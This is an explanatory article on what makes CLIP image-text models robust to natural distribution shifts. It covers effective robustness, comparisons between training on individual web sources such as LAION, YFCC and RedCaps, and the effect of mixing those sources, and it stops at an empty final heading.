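# Training CLIP on Individual Web Sources, and What Happens When the Sources Are Mixed

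## What is being measured when CLIP is called robust?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training a model to match images with their captions. The trained model can then classify images given only the names of the classes. OpenAI introduced the method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained its own models on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Other groups have since trained CLIP models on public data, so the name now refers to the technique as well as OpenAI's models.

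Much of the interest in CLIP came from its robustness, meaning how well its accuracy holds up when the test images differ in kind from the usual ones. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most earlier models lost about 12 percentage points on a rebuilt version of ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, while OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6. OpenAI kept its training data private, so outsiders had to use public collections to work out where this robustness came from. Their experiments compare data sources, each of which is one website or crawl from which someone collected image-text pairs, together with the filtering applied to it. These comparisons need a measure that separates robustness from plain accuracy.

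### How CLIP matches images with text

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The similarity of a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. The model computes the similarity of every image in the batch with every caption, which gives an N × N table with the true pairs on its diagonal. The only supervision is the knowledge of which caption came with which image, as the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026) points out. No class labels enter. If u_i is the vector of image i and v_j that of caption j, both scaled to length 1, their cosine similarity is the product s_ij = u_i · v_j, and the contrastive loss that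 training minimises is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. The temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities change with similarity, and training adjusts it along with the encoders. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The loss falls as the model gives matching images and captions higher similarity than mismatched ones.

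Because CLIP learns only from image-caption pairs, a source with no captioned drawings of guitars does not directly train it to place such drawings near the word "guitar".

To classify an image, the user inserts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a {label}", and the text encoder converts the result into a vector for that class. Users often average the vectors from several templates for each class. The image encoder converts the image into a vector as well. The similarities between the image vector and the class vectors serve as class scores (logits), and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Zero-shot accuracy is the accuracy of these predictions on a test for which the model received no training examples.

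### Four shifted versions of ImageNet

Researchers measure CLIP's robustness by comparing its accuracy on ImageNet's test images with its accuracy on test sets that show some or all of the same classes in a different kind of unmodified image. This change is called a natural distribution shift. The 2012 version of ImageNet, which most researchers use, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Synthetic shifts, made by adding noise or blur to existing pictures, are different, and a model can withstand them without doing any better on natural shifts. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), the central study of CLIP's data sources, uses four natural shifts.

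ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these distribution shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images for the same 1,000 classes, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models they tested still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers attribute the loss to slightly harder images and think it unlikely that years of tuning against the old test set caused it.

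ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions, such as drawings, paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) chose classes whose renditions are easy to find (strawberries are easier than radiators). Using fewer classes also meant that annotators didn't have to tell a painted Norwich terrier from a painted Norfolk terrier. The shift is large for a model trained on ImageNet because ImageNet's labellers were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), while web data have no such rule.

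*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The images came from searches for black-and-white pictures, with irrelevant results removed by hand. Classes left with fewer than 50 images were filled out with flipped and rotated copies. ImageNet-R later included line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, but not the mirrored duplicates. The two test sets therefore overlap, so a source's results on them are not fully independent.

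ObjectNet contains photographs of objects against unusual backgrounds, turned at odd angles and seen from unfamiliar viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Critics have questioned some of its labels, but accuracy still drops substantially after accounting for them.

Choosing among 113 or 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so a model could look robust just because the shifted test has fewer classes. To prevent this, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) computes the reference accuracy on only the ImageNet classes that the shifted test contains.

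### Why the drop alone misleads

The drop from reference accuracy to shifted accuracy, the obvious measure of robustness, is flawed because it changes with accuracy itself. Recht and colleagues found that each point gained on the original ImageNet test brought more than one point on ImageNet-V2, so better models had smaller drops even without any special feature to protect them from the shift. A classifier that guesses at random is useless, yet it shows no drop because it scores about one in a thousand on both tests.

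Ranking models by shifted accuracy does not solve the problem either. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% under the shift and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second model ranks higher on the shifted test, even though its lead shrank from ten points to one. A fair comparison has to measure each model's shifted accuracy against what one would expect given its reference accuracy.

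When shifted accuracy is plotted against reference accuracy, ordinary models fall close to a single line. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, and among the 78 that had no special robustness training, a line fit the results almost perfectly for ImageNet-V2 (r² of 1.00) and closely for ObjectNet (0.95). *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and to tasks as different from ImageNet as classifying satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras.

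The line is straightest on a transformed scale. Miller and colleagues apply the probit, the inverse Φ⁻¹ of the normal cumulative distribution function, to both accuracies. It maps 50% to 0 and stretches the scale towards the ends, so going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25 and going from 90% to 99% is a step of 1.04. Taori and colleagues use the closely related logit. It is less clear how much the choice of scale matters. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), Mania and Sra obtain an r² of 0.988 for ImageNet-V2 with no transformation, and a line made of two straight pieces fits practically as well as the probit line. They warn that the probit may fit so well only by chance, because of the particular models tested.

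For the study of data, the more important question is which changes keep a model on the same line. Using CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation, optimiser and length of training, and trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the data. All of these changes moved models along the line without moving them off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models to a different line. Models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite images but moved to a different one for wildlife photographs.

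A toy model from the same paper shows how both things can happen. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the images of each form a round Gaussian cloud with centre yμ and spread σ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift move the centre to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change the spread to γσ. Substituting these into the same formula gives

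$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{reference accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it, so the last term nearly vanishes. Good and bad classifiers then fall on the same line, with slope α/γ. But if the training data contain information about Δ, the last term need not be small, and a model can sit above the line. Miller and colleagues allow for this in models trained on additional data. The derivation covers only linear classifiers, and its two Gaussian clouds differ greatly from web images.

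The regularity also has exceptions. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, models with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports curved relations, even on probit axes, for data with spurious correlations, where an incidental feature such as the background tends to accompany a class. On ImageNet-A, an ImageNet variant containing only images that a particular older model got wrong, the line bends sharply at one point. None of these is among the four shifts above, but they are a reason to check that models fall on a line before measuring distances from it.

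### Effective robustness, with an invented example

Taori and colleagues turn the line into a measure. They fit it to a set of baseline models, usually ones trained on ImageNet alone, and write β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the fit predicts at reference accuracy x (a function, unrelated to the β of the toy model). The effective robustness of a model f is what it achieves beyond that prediction:

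$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{reference}}(f)\big)$$

The numbers in the following table are invented, using an assumed baseline line with slope 1 and intercept −0.7 on probit axes. For a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet, Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.25. Subtracting 0.7 gives −0.45, and Φ(−0.45) is about 33%. Models A and B were trained on the baseline source, and C and D on a second source. B had more data than A, and D had more than C.

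| Invented model | ImageNet | Shifted test | Drop | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: baseline source, less data | 60.0% | 32.8% | 27.2 | 32.8% | 0 |
| B: baseline source, more data | 75.0% | 49.0% | 26.0 | 49.0% | 0 |
| C: second source, less data | 60.0% | 45.0% | 15.0 | 32.8% | 12.2 |
| D: second source, more data | 75.0% | 61.6% | 13.4 | 49.0% | 12.6 |

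From A to B, shifted accuracy rises by 16 points but effective robustness stays at zero, because both models lie on the same line. From A to C, shifted accuracy rises by 12 points with no change on ImageNet, because C lies on a higher line. B still has the higher shifted accuracy, so it is the better choice if only B and C are available and that score is all that matters. But C's source is better for this shift, because training on more of its data leads to D, which beats B on the shifted test at the same ImageNet accuracy. When researchers call one source more robust than another, they mean that its line is higher.

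This is also why they train several models per source. A single model gives only one point, which isn't enough to determine a line. The gap in percentage points also depends on where along the lines it is measured. In the invented example, it is about 12 points at 60% accuracy on ImageNet and would shrink to 7 at 95%, even though the lines are parallel on probit axes. Real lines can also differ in slope.

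Ideally, a model lies on the diagonal, where its accuracy on the shifted test set equals its accuracy on the reference set. This is a sensible target for ImageNet-V2 at least, since people label it about as accurately as ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues describe effective robustness as movement towards this diagonal. They avoid calling ImageNet "in-distribution" for CLIP because it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a model trained on general web data. Instead, they compare accuracy on two test sets, using ImageNet as the reference by convention, a choice that later work questions.

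An intervention can raise a model's effective robustness by ruining its accuracy, because this moves the model towards random guessing, which lies on the diagonal and so above the baseline. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much an intervention changes accuracy on the shifted test set, and say a useful intervention should improve both.

### The part played by training data

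Taori and colleagues found that, by this measure, few existing techniques helped against natural shifts. The clearest gains came from models trained on much more data than ImageNet, but on ImageNet-V2 these gains were small, reaching 2.1 points at best. Quantity alone was not enough, since one model trained on 300 million images, about 300 times the usual amount, scored −0.23. Gains were larger on ImageNet-R, where additional data brought up to 29.1 points and some techniques without additional data also did well.

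OpenAI's CLIP models closed up to three quarters of the gap between reference and shifted accuracy, but they differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues considered the possible causes one by one and concluded that the training distribution, meaning the kind of images in the data, accounted for nearly all of the robustness. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images and trained both CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on this set, ImageNet-Captions. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's. Fang and colleagues then trained an image encoder on the pictures alone from YFCC-15M, a set of some 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does show effective robustness. For the final classification stage, they used only the 1.7 million images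 whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting model used no language model but came close to CLIP in effective robustness and in accuracy (35.7% against 37.9% on ImageNet, 18.8% against 19.9% on average across the shifted tests). Contrastive losses applied to ImageNet images produced little or no effective robustness, and changing the prompts raised it only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size by citing earlier experiments in which models trained on random subsets of a training set stayed on the same line.

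The case against language as the source of CLIP's robustness is strong because it rests on comparisons over identical images. The case against dataset size is more indirect. Taori and colleagues had cautioned that their subsets were all smaller than ImageNet, and that more data might start to affect robustness only beyond some larger size. Fang and colleagues credit a "more diverse" distribution, but their experiments compare two datasets without isolating diversity from their other differences. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one of the two held fewer than a million images. Both datasets also came from Flickr, which left open how Wikipedia, Reddit, stock photographs or a general crawl of the web would compare. Nguyen and colleagues addressed that question by training CLIP on six sources separately.

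## How robust is CLIP when it is trained on one web source alone?

OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* includes an early test of how much the source matters, comparing training on YFCC's Flickr photographs with training on the company's private collection. The two gave about equal average accuracy across many classification tests, but differed by more than 10% on some tests of fine distinctions. YFCC gave better results for birds and flowers, and the private collection for cars and pets. OpenAI's researchers suspected that a model does well on the subjects that appear most often in its training data. They also warned that the same Flickr pictures made up 3.7% of the private collection, which could make the two sources look more alike than they are.

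That test measured only accuracy. To compare the sources' effective robustness, Nguyen and colleagues collected about 72 million pairs from their six sources and examined the resulting linear trends on the four shifts. No source had the highest trend on all four.

### The six sources

The table gives the number of pairs Nguyen and colleagues obtained from each source. Alt-text is a web page's description of an image for readers who cannot see it.

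| Source | Origin | Pairs used | Images | Captions | Earlier filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 million | Users' photographs, in the subset OpenAI had used for its own test | Titles and descriptions by the uploader | Hand-written rules, which kept roughly one pair in seven |
| LAION | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 2014–2021 | 15.5 million | Random sample of a much larger collection | Alt-text | Minimum similarity of image and caption according to an OpenAI CLIP model; only images tagged as unlikely to be unsafe for work |
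| CC-12M (Conceptual Captions) | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million | Web images whose alt-text passed the filters | Alt-text | Rules on the caption's nouns and their match with the image |
| RedCaps | Reddit, 2008–2020 | 11.9 million | Posts from 350 hand-picked forums, mostly photographs, few people | Post titles | At least two upvotes; automatic removal of faces, sexual images and offensive terms |
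| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million | Pictures on Wikipedia pages | The captions shown with the pictures | English only |
| Shutterstock | A stock-image website, 2021 | 15.5 million | Stock photographs and graphics | Literal descriptions | None mentioned |

In the six-source study, WIT always means the Wikipedia data, although OpenAI uses the same abbreviation for its private collection.

Flickr users wrote YFCC's captions for their own audience. Some captions name the subject, such as "Mariposa Butterfly", while others are jokes or notes about the day the picture was taken. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), which compares learning with and without captions, describes YFCC's text as varied and often complementary to the image. A complementary caption adds something the picture does not show, so it gives the model less help connecting the picture with an object's name.

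LAION and CC-12M both take alt-text from general web pages, but their builders filtered it very differently. LAION's builders used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its text, and dropped every pair below 0.3. Conceptual Captions (CC) was filtered with rules instead. According to *RedCaps* (Desai, Kaul and colleagues, 2021), these rules discard captions that have no nouns or whose nouns do not match the labels an automatic tagger assigns to the image. Such filtering reduced CC-3M, the smaller predecessor of CC-12M, from 5 billion pairs to 3.3 million.

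CC-3M's builders also replaced proper nouns with general terms, so that "Justin Timberlake" became "pop artist". CC-12M is less strict. Its sample captions in Nguyen and colleagues' paper mention Samsung Galaxy phones and a Legend of Zelda costume, though a placeholder replaces one person's name. Many of these samples describe goods for sale or stock illustrations.

Desai and colleagues built RedCaps from 350 subreddits, which are Reddit's topic forums, where people mostly post photographs and titles tend to describe the picture. They avoided forums devoted to memes, drawings or screenshots, and those mainly for sharing pictures of people. They cleaned the text only lightly, putting it in lower case and removing emojis and anything in brackets, such as the camera model. The resulting captions are conversational. "I don't" and "this is my" are among the most frequent phrases, whereas in CC-3M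 "a white background" and "illustration of a" rank near the top. RedCaps also has a wider vocabulary, with 95,777 distinct words that occur at least ten times, against 21,223 in CC-3M, although CC-3M is about a quarter of the size and had lost most of its proper nouns.

Automatic filters then cut RedCaps from 13.4 million pairs to 12 million. Most of the loss came from a face detector, which removed 1.2 million images to protect people's privacy. When Desai and colleagues checked 5,000 of its detections, only 32% were correct, and most of the rest were masked faces, statues and animals. The filter therefore also removed many ordinary pictures, including some of sculptures, which are among the renditions in ImageNet-R.

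Wikipedia's captions identify particular things, such as a banknote that Paul Revere engraved in 1778, a politician at a ceremony, or a mountain. Shutterstock's captions describe what anyone could see in the image, such as a hand-drawn eucalyptus plant on a white background. Many of the Shutterstock sample captions refer to vector graphics, icons or abstract backgrounds, which are rare in the samples from YFCC. Nguyen and colleagues assembled the Shutterstock data themselves, but for the other five sources they started from lists of pairs that others had released.

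### From training runs to a trend for each source

Nguyen and colleagues used the same training setup for every source. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and the code came from OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP. Training ran for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Each batch held 1,024 pairs, 128 on each of eight GPUs, which is a thirty-second of OpenAI's batch size. They used the AdamW optimiser with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve. They altered the training images as OpenAI did, for example by random cropping.

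Nguyen and colleagues obtained a trend for each source by varying the number of training pairs and settings such as the number of epochs. More data or longer training raises accuracy on both tests, so the models trained on one source spread out along that source's line.

Comparing the lines removes the advantage of a source with more pairs, provided that the number of pairs moves a model along its line and not off it. Miller and colleagues found that training set size has this effect for CIFAR-10. The six-source experiment also tests this, because models trained on different amounts of data from one source would not fall on one line if the size of the training set mattered in some other way. The test covers only models with at least 10% accuracy on ImageNet, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the lines stay straight below that.

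The published RedCaps files group posts by forum and year, so the first million pairs would have come from only a few forums. To get a random subset, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the whole list before downloading it.

The common recipe trains for more steps on some sources than on others. One pass through LAION takes about 15,100 batches and one through WIT about 4,900, so after 16 epochs the LAION model has taken about 242,000 training steps and the WIT model about 79,000. If WIT's models reach lower accuracies as a result, comparing them with the best LAION models requires extending WIT's line beyond its last point.

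A larger limitation is that sources differ in several ways at once. Moving from RedCaps to Shutterstock changes the subjects of the pictures, the share of drawings among them, the style of the captions and the filters. The experiment can show that the choice of source matters, but not which of these differences matter. Finding that out requires experiments that change one of them and keep the others the same.

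An OpenAI model helped choose the pairs in LAION. What that model had learned from its private data about which captions fit which pictures therefore influenced what later models could learn from LAION. A high LAION trend is evidence about filtered web data, but only weak evidence about how robust a model trained on raw Common Crawl pages would be. Nguyen and colleagues suggest comparing LAION with an unfiltered sample from the same archive, but they did not run that comparison.

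### Results on the four shifts

On ImageNet-V2, models trained on any of the six sources follow the same trend, so once a model's ImageNet accuracy is known, knowing which of the six it was trained on does not help to predict its ImageNet-V2 accuracy. The shared trend could still lie above the baseline of models trained on ImageNet, so CLIP may still have effective robustness on this test set. The result makes sense because the makers of ImageNet-V2 tried to copy ImageNet as closely as they could. Anyone who tested robustness on ImageNet-V2 alone would have concluded that the choice of source was unimportant.

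Nguyen and colleagues report that CLIP models trained on LAION, CC-12M or Shutterstock do much better than those trained on YFCC, RedCaps or WIT on ImageNet-R, a test set that includes drawings, paintings and sculptures. On ImageNet-Sketch, the model trained on Shutterstock does best. The two results agree, though the test sets share some images.

RedCaps is in the weaker group on ImageNet-R, but it has the highest effective robustness of the six sources on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in odd positions and unusual surroundings. No single ranking of the sources by quality would be right for both tests. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs testing on several distribution shifts before anyone can call it robust.

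Careful curation did not guarantee a good result either. Wikipedia's volunteers select pictures and write captions more carefully than is usual on the web, yet WIT leads on none of the four shifts. Its small size should not explain this, since effective robustness is meant to account for the number of training pairs. A better explanation may be that the editors choose pictures to illustrate encyclopaedia articles, and a portrait of a politician can do that well without helping a model recognise a broom from a strange angle. RedCaps shows that human selection is not a handicap in itself, since Desai and colleagues chose all its forums by hand.

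Nguyen and colleagues find that LAION and CC-12M have similar effective robustness on every shift, even though a CLIP model filtered LAION and rules about nouns filtered CC-12M. Both datasets use alt-text from general web pages. This suggests that the source of the image-text pairs mattered more than the type of filter, but a comparison of only two datasets is weak evidence. The effects of the filters might have happened to cancel out.

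The size of these differences is harder to determine than their order, because Nguyen and colleagues plot and describe the trends without giving numbers for the slopes or gaps. They note that the slopes differ between sources, so the gap between two sources can widen or narrow as accuracy rises. The order that holds for models trained on up to 15 million pairs might therefore change for much more accurate models, and testing this would require larger experiments.

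### How much a source teaches per pair

A trend line doesn't show how many pairs a model needs to reach a given point on it. Suppose two sources share one trend on ObjectNet, but to reach 25% on ImageNet, a model needs 5 million pairs from the first or 10 million from the second. Their effective robustness is the same, but the first is the better choice for anyone who can train on only 5 million pairs.

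Nguyen and colleagues measured this data efficiency in separate runs by training CLIP models on random subsets of each source, ranging from 1 million to at most 15 million pairs. They recorded each model's zero-shot error, the share of images it misclassifies, on ImageNet and the four shifted tests. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds, averaged the results and plotted the logarithm of the error.

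The logarithm is useful because error often falls roughly as a power of the amount of data. If E is the error after training on n pairs, and a and b are constants for one source and one test, then

$$E = a\,n^{-b}, \qquad \log E = \log a - b\log n$$

A larger b means that each doubling of the data removes a larger share of the remaining errors. With b = 0.1, doubling the data cuts the error by about 7%, and with b = 0.2, by about 13%. If two sources have the same b but different a, the ratio between their errors is the same at every dataset size.

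Error fell at very different rates across the six sources, and the differences depended on the test. LAION and CC-12M, which had looked alike on all four shifts, also behaved differently in these runs when there were few training pairs, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the difference as subtle. They present the runs as a first look with minimal tuning of the training settings, so part of the difference between any two sources could be due to settings that happened to suit one of them better.

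A source with low effective robustness can still produce the most accurate model on the shifted test if the model's accuracy rises quickly enough with more data. Nguyen and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to later work. Much larger experiments, with models trained on up to two billion pairs, also suggest that the source affects the rate of improvement. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* (Cherti, 2023) reports that LAION-trained models and OpenAI's models improve differently with scale despite having identical architectures.

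### CC-12M against YFCC in a later experiment

Researchers who propose a new training method often compare it with ordinary CLIP on several datasets, so their tables include results for CLIP trained on a single source. *ITO* (2026), for example, trains ordinary CLIP separately on several collections, including 11 million pairs from CC-12M and 14 million from YFCC. The paper's own method matches two altered views of each image with the same caption and adds a temporary module that combines image and text during training. The image encoder is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and training lasts 30 epochs.

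*ITO* reports accuracy without fitting trends or computing effective robustness. By luck, however, plain CLIP reached nearly the same ImageNet accuracy on both sources, which allows a comparison all the same. Write x₁ and x₂ for the ImageNet accuracies of two models, s₁ and s₂ for their shifted accuracies, and β for the baseline prediction. The difference in their effective robustness is then

$$\rho_1 - \rho_2 = (s_1 - s_2) - \big(\beta(x_1) - \beta(x_2)\big)$$

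If x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, the second bracket is close to zero for any baseline, so the difference in shifted accuracy is close to the difference in effective robustness.

| Training data and method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-12M, plain CLIP | 36.7% | 31.5% | 45.6% | 24.5% | 22.4% | 8.5% |
| YFCC, plain CLIP | 36.4% | 31.9% | 22.9% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 20.2% |
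| CC-12M, new method | 45.5% | 39.3% | 60.6% | 36.0% | 28.6% | 12.7% |
| YFCC, new method | 44.3% | 38.6% | 32.7% | 16.8% | 22.8% | 25.6% |

Plain CLIP models trained on the two sources differ by 0.4 points on ImageNet-V2, consistent with the shared trend that Nguyen and colleagues found. The CC-12M model leads by 22.7 points on ImageNet-R, which also agrees with their findings, and by 15.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch. The ImageNet-Sketch gap looks smaller mainly because both models score lower there, and on the probit scale both gaps are about 0.63. On ObjectNet, the CC-12M model leads by only 4.8 points.

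The order reverses on ImageNet-A, which Nguyen and colleagues did not use. YFCC leads by 11.7 points on this set of images that an older model got wrong. One source can therefore be far behind another on one shift and far ahead on a different one, even when the models trained on them match on ImageNet.

The comparison is rougher than one between fitted trends. There is only one model for each combination of source and method, so some differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. The reference accuracy also covers all ImageNet classes, not just those in ImageNet-R or ObjectNet, and two models with equal overall accuracy could differ on the shared classes. CC-12M's model scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because it has fewer classes to choose from. Chance and the class mismatch are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 22.7 points, but the 4.8-point gap on ObjectNet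 is less certain.

The new method raises accuracy on every test in the table for both sources, but it does not close the gap between them. A further variant, which also uses separate parts of each caption, gives the best YFCC result on ImageNet-R, 34.1%, and scores 44.4% on ImageNet. Plain CLIP trained on CC-12M scores 11.5 points higher on ImageNet-R, even though its ImageNet accuracy is nearly eight points lower. *ITO* also trains three other published methods on CC-12M, and they score between 50.7% and 53.0% on ImageNet-R. For this shift, at least, switching from YFCC to CC-12M raised accuracy more than any of the changes in method.

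The tables also include a case where accuracy and effective robustness favour different sources. Plain CLIP trained on 2.9 million pairs from CC-3M scores 14.8% on ImageNet and 16.0% on ImageNet-R. The YFCC model scores higher on ImageNet-R, at 22.9%, but its ImageNet accuracy is more than twice that of the CC-3M model. The YFCC model is better for drawings, though Conceptual Captions may be the better source to expand.

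These results also fit OpenAI's observation about birds, flowers, cars and pets. On a test of flower species, *ITO* reports 53.6% for YFCC and 32.5% for CC-12M. The scores are 22.6% and 59.7% for pet breeds, and 2.7% and 21.0% for car models. YFCC is again better for flowers and worse for cars and pets, this time compared with public alt-text instead of OpenAI's private collection.

Results from different papers are harder to combine, even when the papers name the same dataset. Most of these datasets are lists of web addresses, and images disappear or fail to download. CC-12M originally had 12.4 million pairs, but Nguyen and colleagues trained on 9.6 million of them and *ITO* on 11 million. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023), which trained CLIP separately on CC-3M, CC-12M, RedCaps and LAION-400M, had 10 million of the CC-12M pairs and warns that missing images may slightly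 change a model's performance. Comparisons within a single paper avoid this problem because all the methods use the same copy.

### Does the source still matter after further training?

All these results are zero-shot, but people often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on labelled images for their own task. *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning* (Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues, 2023) examines how the original source affects results after fine-tuning. It covers the six sources as well as CC-3M and ImageNet. In an account of the project, Entezari says it involved about 4,000 experiments.

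The source made a large difference when the model had only a few labelled images to learn from, and a smaller one as the number grew. Entezari and colleagues found the same pattern with SimCLR, which learns from pictures alone by matching two altered copies of the same picture, so the pattern is not specific to learning from captions. They also needed 2,000 times more data from LAION to match the results of pretraining on ImageNet with its human labels. These experiments measured accuracy on the new tasks, not effective robustness. The results suggest that the source has the most influence in zero-shot tests.

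Two other comparisons seem to disagree about whether that influence depends on the training method. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* trained CLIP and SimCLR, which learns from images alone, on subsets of Conceptual Captions, YFCC and COCO, a smaller dataset with uniform, descriptive captions. The choice of dataset hardly changed how well SimCLR's features transferred to other tasks, but it changed CLIP's results a great deal. CLIP did worse than SimCLR when trained on 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions or YFCC, but not when trained on COCO. By contrast, Shariatnia, Entezari and colleagues observed that different methods trained on the same source transfer about equally well.

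The two findings can both be true because they hold different things constant. The first compares methods given the same number of images, while Shariatnia and colleagues compare them at the same ImageNet accuracy. Unhelpful captions can make CLIP learn less from each pair, which lowers its accuracy for a given amount of data, without changing how well it transfers once it reaches a given ImageNet accuracy. Similarly, two sources can differ in data efficiency even when their trends coincide.

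Neither study measured effective robustness, so their results don't show whether the trends on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet would hold after fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues list this as an open question, but note that training on a target task can raise accuracy on it while reducing robustness to other shifts. The advantage of a good source might therefore shrink even where it is most needed.

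## What happens when sources are mixed?

No single source was best on every shift, so an obvious next step is to train on several at once. A model trained on both Shutterstock and RedCaps might combine Shutterstock's advantage on sketches with RedCaps's advantage on objects in odd positions. Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea with input mixing, in which they pooled random pairs from several sources and trained one CLIP model on the pool. They did not select pairs for quality or for what they would add to the rest. They used the same image encoder and training recipe as for the single sources, and again obtained several models and a fitted trend for each mixture.

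No mixture in these experiments had more effective robustness on a shift than its best source for that shift. In principle, a mixture's trend could lie above the trends of all its sources if the model combined their different strengths, or below all of them if learning from one source interfered with learning from another.

### YFCC and LAION in equal parts

The first mixture combined YFCC and LAION, two of the largest sources. Training on LAION gives much better results on ImageNet-R than training on YFCC. Nguyen and colleagues drew 7.5 million pairs from each source to keep the total at 15 million. Pooling everything would have given the mixture twice as many pairs as either source, so any benefit could have come from quantity alone.

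At the same ImageNet accuracy, a model trained on the mixture recognises more renditions than a model trained on 15 million YFCC pairs and fewer than a model trained on 15 million LAION pairs.

Because the total number of pairs was fixed, the mixture had only half as many LAION pairs as the LAION model's training set, and it may have lost some of the rarer material that makes LAION useful for drawings. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained on all the pairs they had from both sources, about 30 million. The trend again lay between those of the two sources and nearly coincided with that of the smaller mixture.

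The result for the larger mixture is the more striking of the two because that mixture contained every LAION pair the LAION model was trained on, including all the drawings. Adding 15 million Flickr pairs still lowered effective robustness on renditions. The two mixtures also gave matching results, which suggests that a mixture's trend depends on its proportions and not on the number of pairs, just as the trend for random subsets of one source doesn't depend on their size.

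If the LAION and YFCC pairs are shuffled together, about half of the wrong captions that CLIP must reject for each LAION image come from Flickr. CLIP may be able to reject some of these easily by their style alone, which would make the task less instructive. This could contribute to the result for CLIP, but a later experiment without captions produced the same pattern, so dilution can occur without this effect.

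### Could a different ratio do better?

Mixing the two sources equally might be a poor choice. A small amount of YFCC could add useful variety to LAION without doing much harm, so the best mixture might be mostly LAION. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a better ratio by varying the two shares while keeping the total at 15 million pairs. The exact amounts appear in the plots of *Data as Foundation* (Nguyen, 2026), the lead author's dissertation, which presents the experiments again.

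| YFCC pairs | LAION pairs | LAION's share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 0 | 0% |
| 12 million | 3 million | 20% |
| 10 million | 5 million | 33% |
| 7.5 million | 7.5 million | 50% |
| 5 million | 10 million | 67% |
| 3 million | 12 million | 80% |
| 0 | 15 million | 100% |

As LAION's share grew, the trend line moved smoothly from the YFCC line to the LAION line. No ratio produced a line above both. On shifts where LAION is better than YFCC, the best of these seven recipes is the one with no YFCC. Every mixture had at least 20% YFCC, so the experiment doesn't directly test 1% or 2%, but the smooth trend gives no reason to expect a different pattern there.

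In the same sweep, someone who starts with YFCC alone gains effective robustness on renditions with each portion they replace with LAION. The word "dilution" leaves out this gain because it describes only the loss relative to LAION, the better source here.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the movement as smooth but don't measure it, so it is unclear whether a mixture with 20% YFCC lies a fifth of the way from the LAION line to the YFCC line, or much nearer to one of them. The difference matters when a model trained on the dataset has to handle several distribution shifts.

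### RedCaps, and all six sources together

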